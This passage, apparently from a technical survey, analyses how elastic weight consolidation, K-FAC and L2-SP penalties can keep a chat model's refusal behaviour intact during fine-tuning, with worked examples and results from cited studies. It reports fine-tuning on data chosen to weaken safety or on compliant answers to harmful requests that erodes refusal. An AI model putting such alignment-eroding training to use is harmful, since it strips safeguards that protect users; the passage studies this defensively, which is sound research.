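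The bfloat16 format avoids underflow here because it can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸, but it keeps only two or three significant digits. A running total of equal values stops growing after 256 additions, because the next value is too small to change the rounded total. Developers should therefore square the gradients and sum the squares in 32-bit precision. They can then rescale the totals to an average of 1 and store them at 16 bits.

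Estimating the Fisher information takes little computation compared with training. At about six operations per weight for each token, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens require about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations for a 7-billion-weight model. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under two minutes. Real runs take longer because the model must first write the answers, and processing them one at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. Li, Dangel and colleagues measured 1,250 seconds for the Fisher values in their EWC experiments on small networks, and about eight hours for an experiment that merged eight language models.

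### Shortcuts

Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared batch gradient, and Li, Dangel and colleagues tested whether this could replace the Fisher values. In one EWC test on images, the substitute reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the empirical Fisher. They had to rescale the penalty strength λ to get this result, and accuracy was only 61.5% with the λ that suited the Fisher. They suggest multiplying that λ by the number of examples used for the original Fisher estimate, then searching near the resulting value.

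This shortcut is less useful for protecting an aligned chat model. Developers rarely publish Adam's averages with the weights, so someone who downloads a checkpoint usually cannot reuse them. The averages also depend on the loss used in the last stage of training. After preference optimization, they contain squared gradients of the preference loss, which are not the Fisher information of the model's answers. With Adam's usual setting, they also include gradients from roughly the last 1,000 steps, which were computed at different weights.

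Computing Fisher values only for the LoRA factors A and B saves a great deal of memory, but the values are misleading for a new adapter. The gradient for each factor includes the other factor as a multiplier, so if B starts at zero, every Fisher value for A is zero, and the values for B depend on the random numbers in A.

Zheng and colleagues instead compute a Fisher value for every entry of the full matrix W and penalize the product:

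(λ/2) · ΣF_jk · (BA)_jk²

Here j and k are the row and column of each entry. On ten image tasks, this penalty reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for separate penalties on the two factors and 83.0% without EWC. It used 6 GB of extra memory, compared with 4 GB for the separate penalties. The trace formula that makes L2-SP efficient under LoRA does not work here, because each entry of BA has its own penalty weight. The program therefore has to form BA, although it can do so one layer at a time.

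Fisher values computed once on the original pretrained model did worse, at 83.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant sensitivity in the frozen weights. However, that model had not yet learned the tasks the penalty was meant to protect. An aligned checkpoint already refuses harmful requests, so this result is weak evidence against computing its Fisher values once in advance.

Random projection compresses each gradient into a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the products gᵀΔθ, so the average of their squares estimates ΔθᵀFΔθ, including the interactions between weights. Those interactions can be important. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that the diagonal missed nearly all of the Fisher matrix in a small image generator.

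Springer and colleagues used projection to score models after fine-tuning, and it works well for that. It does not produce a Fisher value for each weight, so it cannot be used directly in the EWC penalty. The compression also adds noise, which can hide a small inner product between two long vectors.

### A recipe for refusal and helpfulness

The following procedure uses sampled answers and gives refusal and helpfulness a chosen share of the protection.

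1. Collect several hundred prompts in each of three sets: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary instructions. Include borderline cases, and keep separate prompts for testing.
2. Load the aligned checkpoint with its usual chat format and system prompt. Merge any alignment adapter into the weights, and switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.
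3. Have the model write an answer to each prompt at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. A lower temperature or a cutoff would sample from a different distribution. Write several answers to each borderline prompt.
4. For each answer, compute the gradient of the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt. Square every entry, divide by the number of tokens in the answer, and add the result to a 32-bit total for that set.
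5. Divide each total by the number of answers to get that set's Fisher values. Then normalize each set by dividing its values by their average over all weights.
6. Multiply each set by a chosen share, such as 0.4 for harmful requests and 0.3 for each of the others, and add them together.
7. Cap the most extreme values and add a small constant to all of them. Rescale the result to an average of 1 and store it.
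8. Try values of λ spaced by factors of 10, then search more finely around the best one. Compare refusal, over-refusal and new-task performance on prompts that played no part in the Fisher estimate.

Step 3 should keep the model's own answers, even if some are undesirable. Replacing an occasional harmful answer with a refusal would turn the estimate into an empirical Fisher and remove the samples that contribute most. Including a harmful answer does not train the model to repeat it.

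Computing the Fisher values separately on two halves of the prompts and comparing them can catch serious errors. If the largest values fall on different weights in each half, the sample is too small.

The other check tests the scale of the values before step 5 rescales them. It raises or lowers every weight by the same small amount ε, with signs chosen at random, and measures the KL divergence per token from the original model. Over several repetitions, the divergence should average about ½ε² · ΣFᵢ, because random signs make the interactions between weights cancel. A mismatch by a factor of 100 would point to a mistake such as squaring an averaged gradient or losing small values to rounding.

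Rescaling to an average of 1 also makes λ easier to interpret, because λ is then the average stiffness per weight and can be compared directly with α in L2-SP. λ still needs tuning, since two estimators with the same average can distribute the protection differently. Wiest rescaled every estimator this way, and on the language tasks the selected λ was still 30 times as large for the empirical Fisher as for sampled tokens. EWC had so little effect on those tasks that the choice of λ may have been mostly noise.

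## Where the diagonal quadratic approximation fails

The EWC penalty estimates the increase in loss by adding a separate term for each weight, using Fisher values computed at the aligned checkpoint. This estimate can be wrong if weights interact, because the effect of changing two of them together is then not the sum of their separate effects. It can also be wrong far from the checkpoint, because the Fisher values change as the weights change.

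### Weights that act together

Suppose a model has two weights and this Fisher matrix:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| θ₂ | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The off-diagonal entries measure how the effects of the two weights combine. The full formula, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, gives a penalty of 100 for raising both weights by 1, but only 1 for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. Keeping only the diagonal entries gives 50.5 for both moves. Since those entries are equal, EWC is identical here to L2-SP with α = 50.5λ.

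This is the earlier two-weight example rotated by 45 degrees. The Fisher values of 100 and 1 now belong to the sum and the difference of the weights, and the task loss is lowest at θ₁ = 1.41 and θ₂ = 0. With λ = 0.1, a penalty that uses the full matrix moves the weights to 0.71 and −0.58. Moving θ₂ does not help the new task, but it cancels most of the damage from moving θ₁. The alignment loss is 0.83 and the task loss is 0.42, the same as for EWC in the original example. The diagonal penalty leaves θ₂ at 0, so θ₁ can move only to 0.18 if the alignment loss is to stay at 0.83, and the task loss is then 0.76.

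Correlations like this arise when two weights feed the same neuron from inputs that tend to be active together. Raising both weights adds their effects on the neuron, while opposite changes cancel. The error can grow with the number of weights. If 4,096 weights affect the output only through their sum and all move by the same amount, the true increase in loss is 4,096 times the diagonal estimate. This example is extreme, but gradient descent does tend to move such weights together, because inputs that are active together give them similar gradients.

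Tuning λ cannot correct the error, because the diagonal approximation underestimates the loss increase for some weight changes and overestimates it for others. The random-sign check in the recipe above would also miss the error, because half of the sign combinations in the two-weight example increase the loss by 100 and half increase it by 1. Their average is 50.5, exactly what the diagonal approximation predicts.

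### Noise in a network that plays Breakout

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher values by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on the Atari game Breakout. They measured the network's score over ten full games, with new noise at every time step. The network tolerated noise better when they made it larger on weights with low Fisher values than when they spread it evenly. Networks trained on other games showed the same pattern, so the Fisher values did contain useful information about which weights were important.

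They then confined the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher information, would not affect the output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it had with the noise shaped by the Fisher values. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights, and suspected that this was its main limitation.

Correlated weights probably don't explain this result. If a weight's Fisher value is exactly zero, its off-diagonal entries must also be zero, so the full matrix would also have predicted no damage. More likely, the noise was too large for the quadratic approximation to hold, or the Fisher estimate missed some situations in the game. Either explanation supports adding a small constant to every Fisher value, as in the blend with L2-SP.

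### Refusal depends on combinations of layers

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusal by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested one pair of models based on Qwen and one based on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

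In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts and 33 on 100 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, produced 8 and 2, respectively. An anchor that protects these MLP weights would therefore tend to preserve refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

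Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any single block in the Qwen pair, with 13 refusals on the same 100 prompts. These layers also came first in each of six searches that added the most useful block at each step. This is encouraging for EWC, which has an advantage over L2-SP only if some weights matter more than others.

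However, the blocks' effects were not additive. In the Llama pair, copying each of the eight blocks alone produced 3 refusals in total on 30 prompts from one benchmark, while copying them all together produced 21. On another benchmark the figures were 1 and 17. In five of the six searches, adding a block reduced refusals at least once. These declines are weaker evidence than the gains from combining blocks. On the 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 64 with six blocks to 61 with all seven, which could easily be chance. The search also picks the highest-scoring combination at each step, which inflates every score except the last, when only one block is left to add.

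One plausible reading is that the model refuses only when the combined signal from several blocks is strong enough. The blocks would affect refusal through their sum, like the correlated weights above. Fine-tuning that slightly weakened several blocks could do much more damage than a sum of separate penalties predicts. But copying whole blocks changes the weights far more than a typical fine-tuning run does, so the experiment does not directly measure the Fisher matrix near the aligned checkpoint.

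### Kronecker-factored Fisher matrices

A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes more than 500 terabytes to store at two bytes per entry. The usual compromise is the Kronecker-factored approximation, or K-FAC, which keeps the interactions within each layer and ignores those between layers.

Let x be the input to a layer and δ the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight in row j and column k is δⱼxₖ, so the Fisher entry that links two weights is an average of δⱼδⱼ′ · xₖxₖ′. K-FAC treats the δ part and the x part as independent and averages them separately. It needs only two matrices per layer:

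S = average of xxᵀ, and G = average of δδᵀ

If ΔW is the layer's displacement from the checkpoint, the penalty is:

(λ/2) · trace(ΔWᵀ G ΔW S), summed over layers

For a single neuron whose two inputs tend to be active together, S has large off-diagonal entries, so K-FAC can represent the matrix in the two-weight example. K-FAC is less accurate for language models because each weight matrix acts on every token, so the gradient of an answer is a sum of many products δxᵀ.

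Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, introduced the K-FAC version of EWC. They trained a small network on 50 digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Its average accuracy stayed above 90%, which was much higher than the diagonal version's and almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data at once.

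They also trained a network on five image datasets in sequence, where K-FAC raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.3%. Almost all of the gain came from the last two datasets, where accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.8% and from 53.3% to 58.8%. On the first three, the two versions differed by at most 0.2 points. In this test, the better approximation mainly made new tasks easier to learn, as it does in the two-weight example. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern after replacing separate penalties on the two LoRA factors with one on their product. Their score for retaining old tasks barely moved, from 94.2 to 94.5, while the score for learning new ones rose from 96.5 to 98.0.

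Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested K-FAC on language models with LoRA. They fine-tuned two OPT models on several datasets, including MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on text like that used in pretraining:

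| Model and new data | Before | No penalty | Diagonal EWC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, MNLI | 15.40 | 523.7 | 18.67 | 17.24 |
| OPT-350M, WikiText-103 | 15.40 | 31.74 | 16.87 | 16.08 |
| OPT-1.3B, MNLI | 11.18 | 23.55 | 11.72 | 11.45 |
| OPT-1.3B, WikiText-103 | 11.18 | 24.32 | 13.45 | 11.55 |

The diagonal approximation prevented most of the damage, and K-FAC prevented some of the rest. The two performed similarly on the new tasks. K-FAC helped more when a speech synthesizer was adapted to one speaker. The similarity of the synthesizer's output to nine other speakers fell from 0.293 to 0.203 without a penalty, to 0.224 with the diagonal approximation, and to 0.280 with K-FAC.

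On and Beigi (2026), in *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?*, compared the diagonal approximation with a reduced form of K-FAC on a speech-recognition model. On recordings held out to measure retention, the error rate was 21.5% with K-FAC and 21.9% with the diagonal, a difference far from statistically significant. Training without a penalty did better than both, at 20.7%, because the new data improved performance on those recordings, so there was no forgetting to prevent. They cite a result more favorable to K-FAC from McInerney and colleagues (2021), who trained a language model to link medical terms to database entries and found that K-FAC reduced forgetting by 51%, compared with 27% for the diagonal.

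None of these experiments measured refusal. If refusal depends on interactions between layers, as the work of Zong and colleagues suggests, K-FAC would miss those interactions too.

### What K-FAC costs

K-FAC's matrices S and G together take twice as much memory as the diagonal for a square layer, and about three times as much for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. K-FAC also needs more data. When the Fisher was estimated from 20 examples, Chen and Garner's smaller model had a perplexity of 21.39 after training on MNLI with K-FAC, worse than the 18.63 it had with the diagonal. With 200 examples, K-FAC was again better, at 17.60 against 18.50. The diagonal did about equally well with 20 examples and with 20,000.

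Computation is the larger burden in full fine-tuning. Multiplying ΔW by both matrices takes about 16,000 operations per weight at every step, as much as training on 2,700 tokens. That adds about 17% to the computation for a step with 16,000 tokens. On and Beigi judged full K-FAC too demanding even for a model with 244 million parameters. They left out layers with a dimension above 2,048 and used at most 100 rows of data per batch to estimate each matrix. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) nevertheless uses K-FAC with large language models, because the full Fisher matrix would be far more demanding.

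LoRA makes K-FAC much cheaper. With ΔW = BA, the trace in the penalty equals:

trace((BᵀGB)(ASAᵀ))

For a rank-16 adapter, both matrices in this product are 16 by 16, and computing them takes about 64 operations per weight. The program never has to form BA, which the diagonal penalty on BA requires. K-FAC can therefore be practical for a developer who already uses LoRA, as long as there is memory for S and G.

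### Low-rank forms

Another way to include interactions is to keep only the directions along which the outputs are most sensitive. These are the leading eigenvectors of F, and the eigenvalue of each gives the sensitivity along it. If the directions are u₁ to u_k and their eigenvalues f₁ to f_k, the penalty is:

(λ/2) · Σ fⱼ(uⱼᵀΔθ)²

Unlike K-FAC, this form can include interactions between layers. Each direction takes as much storage as the diagonal, which is 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. A rank-1 form therefore needs about as much storage as ordinary EWC, but 100 directions would need 1.4 TB.

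In the two-weight example, a rank-1 penalty gives the correct value of 100 for raising both weights, but gives 0 instead of the correct 1 for moving them in opposite directions. In a real model, it would leave billions of directions with no penalty. Adding an L2-SP term would put some penalty on those directions.

Wang and colleagues used a rank-1 penalty to protect the average gradient direction in image generators, whose gradients on different examples point in nearly the same direction. On its own, the penalty had no clear advantage over the diagonal penalty. On ImageNet, the average loss of image quality on earlier tasks was 41.3 with rank-1 and 34.2 with the diagonal. When they also trained the model to match its predecessor on replayed images, the loss fell to 15.2 with rank-1 and 25.8 with the diagonal. They explain that a penalty helps only if some setting of the weights suits both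 the old and new tasks, and that replay guides training toward such a setting.

Using the mean gradient as the direction would not work for EWC when the answers are sampled from the chat model itself. The gradients of the log-probability average to zero over the model's own answers, so their mean over a large sample is mostly noise. A developer would have to compute the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix instead.

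The following table compares the costs for one 4,096 by 4,096 layer, not counting the reference weights:

| Form of F | Numbers stored | Operations per weight, per step | Interactions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 17 million | a few | none |
| Rank 1 | 17 million | a few | along one direction |
| Rank 100 | 1.7 billion | several hundred | along 100 directions |
| K-FAC | 34 million | 16,000 (about 64 with rank-16 LoRA) | within the layer, approximately |
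| Full matrix | 280 trillion | 34 million | all within the layer |

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Even a full Fisher matrix describes the model only near the aligned checkpoint, and fine-tuning may move the weights far from it. Springer and colleagues study how training that starts in a safe direction can still move the weights in directions that refusal is sensitive to.

If a model has 3 billion weights and refusal is sensitive to 1,000 directions, a random update has only about one three-millionth of its squared length along those directions. If fine-tuning updates were random and those directions stayed fixed, training on harmless data would hardly ever damage refusal. It often does, so some researchers conclude that real updates are not random and that the sensitive directions change during training.

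Their explanation, the Alignment Instability Condition, has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the checkpoint, H the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. The d largest eigenvalues are all at least some value f, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Training starts in a safe direction, so ‖Pg‖ is at most ε.
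3. The path bends toward the sensitive directions, so ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ is at least γ.

The product Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights begin to move. In the third condition, P projects that change onto the sensitive directions, and F^(1/2) scales each component by how damaging movement in that direction is.

A model with two directions shows what follows. Let x be a direction with a Fisher value of f and y a direction that does not affect refusal. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −y − cxy and both start at zero. At first the slope along x is zero, so training moves only y, at a rate of 1 per unit of time. But as y grows, the loss gains a slope along x. After time t, the push along x is about ct, so:

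x ≈ ½ct², and alignment loss = ½fx² ≈ fc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the alignment loss by 16. With f = 100 and c = 0.01, for example, the loss rises from 0.00125 at t = 1 to 0.02 at t = 2.

The general proof is less secure than the example. Its lower bound on the damage is a term that grows as t⁴ minus an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger when t is small. The bound can therefore be negative in early training, the only period the theorem covers. The example avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but the result then holds only if the bending outweighs the rotation.

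The t⁴ law describes the mildest case, where the first gradient has no substantial component along a sensitive direction. If it does have one, the damage grows with t² and is larger early on. Poisoned data would probably cause this faster early damage.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues did not measure how damage grows over time, so their experiments do not test the t⁴ law. They also did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding.

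They tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions by computing eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for separate weight matrices of the models. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. However, the test used gradients from only 100 safe answers, and a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence about the models.

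They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model grade the answers to 520 harmful requests. The scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
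| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The Llama model trained with LoRA on dialogue summaries or math was no more harmful than before, although the paper describes the loss of alignment as unavoidable. Training on the same math problems seriously damaged Qwen's alignment. The mechanism that turns training toward the sensitive directions must therefore depend heavily on the model.

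Springer and colleagues' overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, is the EWC penalty with a fuller Fisher matrix and without the factor λ/2. In full fine-tuning it identified both the openly harmful data and the bad advice, but under LoRA it was not clearly related to harm. They suggest two explanations but tested neither. LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant, or the score may omit curvature effects that matter more under LoRA.

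The score's failure under LoRA cannot come simply from using the diagonal, because the score includes interactions within each weight matrix, though a random projection makes them noisy. If the score does not track harm, a low EWC penalty may not guarantee safety under LoRA either. But these models were trained without any penalty and may have moved well beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds. EWC would have kept them closer to the checkpoint, where the score should be more reliable.

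### How a penalty changes the drift

The theorem concerns training without a penalty. The calculation below, which is not from Springer and colleagues, adds EWC to the model with two directions. EWC pulls x back with a force of λfx, so x changes at the rate:

x′ = ct − λfx

Starting from zero, the solution is:

x = (c/λf) · [t − (1 − e^(−λft))/(λf)]

For times much shorter than 1/(λf), x is still about ½ct², because the penalty has no slope at the checkpoint and so cannot stop the path from starting to bend. After about 1/(λf), the penalty's pull toward the checkpoint nearly balances the push away from it, and x grows only in proportion to t. The alignment loss then grows with t² instead of t⁴.

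With f = 100, c = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the change comes at about t = 0.1:

| Training time | Alignment loss, no penalty | Alignment loss, EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000013 | 0.00000007 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.005 |

L2-SP with α = 1 also gives an alignment loss of about 0.005 at t = 10, but it does so by stopping y at about 1, which limits the push along x. With EWC, y reaches 10 because y's Fisher value is zero. Both penalties protect alignment here, but L2-SP gives up most of the progress on the new task.

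The drift that Springer and colleagues describe comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. EWC resists this drift throughout training, so the drift is not in itself an argument against EWC. Their objection applies better to defenses that only remove the unsafe part of the first gradient.

The calculation assumes that the penalty has the right stiffness along x. If x combines many correlated weights, the diagonal approximation can make the penalty far too weak in that direction. In the extreme case of 4,096 weights that act only through their sum, the stiffness is 4,096 times too small, and the pull would not balance the push until about t = 410.

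### Whether the Fisher information stays accurate

The calculation also requires the Fisher information to stay accurate as the weights move. If a direction has a Fisher value of zero at the checkpoint and becomes important later, EWC does not resist movement along it, and the damage can again grow with t⁴.

There is little direct evidence on how much the Fisher information changes during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions rotate, but their experiments use only a Fisher matrix computed at the starting weights. Ritter and colleagues found that recomputing the curvature for all earlier tasks at the latest weights made no significant difference to accuracy over the 50 digit tasks. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, report that fine-tuned language models keep the geometric structure of their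 loss on harmful content. This suggests that Fisher values from the aligned checkpoint could remain useful for some time, but Bach and colleagues worked only with LoRA parameters, so the result may not extend to full fine-tuning.

A developer could recompute the Fisher values during training, which takes extra compute, but the quadratic formula can then overestimate the divergence instead of underestimating it. When the refusal rate in the one-weight model falls from 99.9% to 50%, the true divergence is 0.69. The formula gives 0.024 with the original Fisher value and about 6 with the value recomputed at the new weight. Recomputing therefore works best before refusal has changed much. An output penalty avoids this problem by measuring the divergence directly, but it requires running the model on alignment prompts throughout training.

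## How the two penalties compare on general ability and helpfulness

The errors in EWC's approximations matter in practice only if they remove its advantage over L2-SP. The clearest direct comparisons of the two penalties come from image classifiers. Studies of language models have usually tested only one of them.

### Comparing at equal new-task performance

Both penalties trade new learning for retention, so comparing them at one setting each may only show which setting was stronger. In the earlier two-weight example, L2-SP with α = 20 gives a lower alignment loss than EWC with λ = 0.1 (0.11 against 0.83), but it also achieves less of the possible improvement on the new task (9% against 58%).

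A fair comparison requires training models at many strengths of each penalty and plotting retention against new-task performance. For each penalty, the best models form a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The better penalty is the one whose frontier has higher retention at the new-task performance the developer needs.

Shenfeld and colleagues used this method to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, kept those within two accuracy points of the frontier, and fitted a curve through them. A comparison of anchor penalties should likewise vary the learning rate as well as α and λ. Each method should be tested with the same number of settings, because some results reach the frontier by luck, and extra attempts make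 a method look better than it is.

Researchers cannot reuse the same penalty strength across datasets. In the image experiments of Plested and colleagues, the best strength, α, differed by a factor of 100 between datasets. For cars, it also differed by a factor of 100 depending on which layers the penalty covered.

### Shuffled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with plain gradient descent and with a uniform quadratic penalty, which is the same as L2-SP. They trained a small network on three digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped sharply once the second began. The uniform penalty made that drop much smaller, but the network could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and stayed accurate on the first.

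"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" shows one training curve for the uniform penalty. A weaker penalty would have allowed more learning and more forgetting, so the experiment does not measure how much the two penalties differ in the trade-off between them. The paper's comparison of EWC with dropout was more careful because it included a search over training settings. Dropout alone did not scale to longer series of tasks.

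### Related image tasks

Li and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers with weight decay, L2-SP or a Fisher-weighted version of L2-SP, which is EWC for the inherited weights. They then put the original output layer back and measured how much accuracy each model had lost on its original task. Before fine-tuning, that accuracy was 54.7% for the scene classifier used for indoor scenes and 76.7% for the ImageNet classifier used for the rest. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the percentage points lost on the original one:

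| New task | Weight decay | L2-SP | Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6%, −24.1 | 84.2%, −5.3 | 84.0%, −4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4%, −14.1 | 85.1%, −4.7 | 85.1%, −4.2 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5%, −15.4 | 83.5%, −4.2 | 83.3%, −3.6 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3%, −16.9 | 86.4%, −3.6 | 86.0%, −3.2 |

L2-SP prevented between two thirds and four fifths of the forgetting seen with weight decay. Weight decay itself probably caused some of that forgetting.

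Weighting the penalty by Fisher values preserved only another 0.4 to 0.6 points of accuracy on the original task. On three of the four datasets, the Fisher-weighted version also learned the new task slightly less well, so its better retention may come from a slightly stronger penalty. The dog-breed dataset gives the cleanest comparison, because both versions reached the same accuracy on the new task and the Fisher-weighted one retained half a point more. Li and colleagues chose the strength of both penalties by accuracy on the new task, not retention.

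A crude Fisher estimate does not explain the small gain, because they used the exact estimator.

### Why the Fisher values helped more on shuffled digits

The Fisher values probably helped retention so little on the related image tasks because such tasks depend on the same weights. In a digit image, many pixels are almost always blank, so the weights connected to them have Fisher values near zero. When a new shuffle puts parts of the digits in those positions, the network needs those weights for the new task. EWC lets them change almost freely, while a uniform penalty restricts them as much as all the others. A dog breed classifier, by contrast, can reuse much of what the network learned from ImageNet. The overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured between Fisher matrices fits this explanation.

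The two-weight example shows this effect if the new task's curvatures are also 100 and 1, so that the same weight matters most to both tasks. The Fisher values are still 100 and 1, and the new task's loss is still lowest when both weights are 1. EWC with λ = 1 then moves both weights halfway, which gives an alignment loss of 12.6 and achieves 75.0% of the possible improvement on the new task. L2-SP with α = 99 gives the same alignment loss and achieves 74.5%. In the original example, where the new task needed both weights equally, EWC achieved 58% and L2-SP achieved 24% at equal alignment loss.

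Fine-tuning a chat model on more text is probably more like learning to classify dog breeds than learning to classify shuffled digits, because the new answers rely on the same language skills as the old ones. If so, EWC's advantage over L2-SP in retaining general ability may be small.

### EWC in biomedical pretraining

An early test of EWC on a language model came from Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, with one pass over biomedical articles. They tried four values of λ and three amounts of general text for the Fisher estimate. The table shows average scores:

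| Further pretraining | General tasks | Biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Biomedical text, no protection | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| Biomedical and general text together | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Lower learning rates in earlier layers | 87.7 | 74.4 |
| Replay of some general text | 86.0 | 77.2 |
| EWC | 87.9 | 77.3 |

EWC prevented about 90% of the loss on general tasks. Lower learning rates in the earlier layers prevented 85% without any Fisher values, but the model trained this way gained nothing on the biomedical tasks.

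The evidence for EWC's lead on the biomedical tasks is weaker than the evidence for its retention. The lead comes mostly from one question-answering dataset on which four of the models had identical scores. On the other two datasets, EWC and unprotected training scored within a point of each other.

Arumae and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each test task before scoring it, so their results show how good a starting point each model was for further training. A developer who deploys a chat model needs to know what it can do without that fine-tuning.

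### Full-parameter EWC on Gemma 2

Šliogeris and colleagues applied EWC to every weight of Gemma2-2b-it, a chat model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the next token on a tenth of the Lithuanian web text in a public collection. The Fisher values came from the answers to MMLU. They ran the training six times, with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹².

Each model was tested in English and Lithuanian on seven benchmarks: MMLU, school science (ARC-Easy), reading comprehension (Belebele), grade-school math (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Without EWC, accuracy fell substantially, and the Lithuanian scores often ended below their starting point too. EWC reduced the English losses on all seven benchmarks and improved the Lithuanian results on all but Belebele and TruthfulQA.

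The Lithuanian training text contained little mathematics, so the model kept its mathematical ability only when λ was above about 10⁶. From about 10⁹, its Lithuanian answers became less fluent, as judged by a separate Lithuanian model, and at 10¹² training hardly changed the model. The best setting may therefore lie between 10⁶ and 10⁹, but the experiments included no values in that range.

The study shows that EWC can work on all the weights of a small chat model. Šliogeris and colleagues did not run a uniform penalty, so the study does not show that the Fisher values were responsible, and they acknowledge that they did not compare EWC with other methods. Their learning rate of 0.0002 was more than twice the highest that Shenfeld and colleagues tried on a 3-billion-parameter model. Lithuanian scores fell without EWC, which suggests that the training itself was damaging the model. L2-SP or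 a lower learning rate might have prevented much of that damage too.

### EWC as a baseline

Papers that propose a new method for continual learning often include EWC as a baseline, and it can do very badly there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, including finance, summarization and code completion. They repeated this with three task orders. Their own method, SVC, breaks each weight matrix into components and adjusts the strength of all of them but the direction of only some. These are averages over the twelve combinations of model and order:

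| Method | GSM8K, not trained on | The eight tasks, after the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.7 | 32.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with EWC | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| LoRA | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| SVC | 58.3 | 52.0 |

On this evidence, EWC barely helped mathematical ability, and plain LoRA was far better on both measures. But Wang and colleagues tested only one strength, 0.5, which equals λ = 1 in the formula used here because theirs omits the factor of ½. In the Gemma 2 study, the model kept its mathematical ability only when λ was above about a million. Values of λ from different Fisher estimates are not directly comparable, but Wang and colleagues' penalty was probably too weak, because its results were so close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

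The Fisher values were also meant to protect the earlier tasks in the sequence, not general mathematics or coding, so they were a poor match for the benchmark.

Every task order ended with code completion, which may have changed how the models formatted their answers. A GSM8K score near zero could then partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The results are a good reason not to use EWC without tuning it, but they provide little evidence of how well a tuned version would work.

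### L2-SP and the alignment tax

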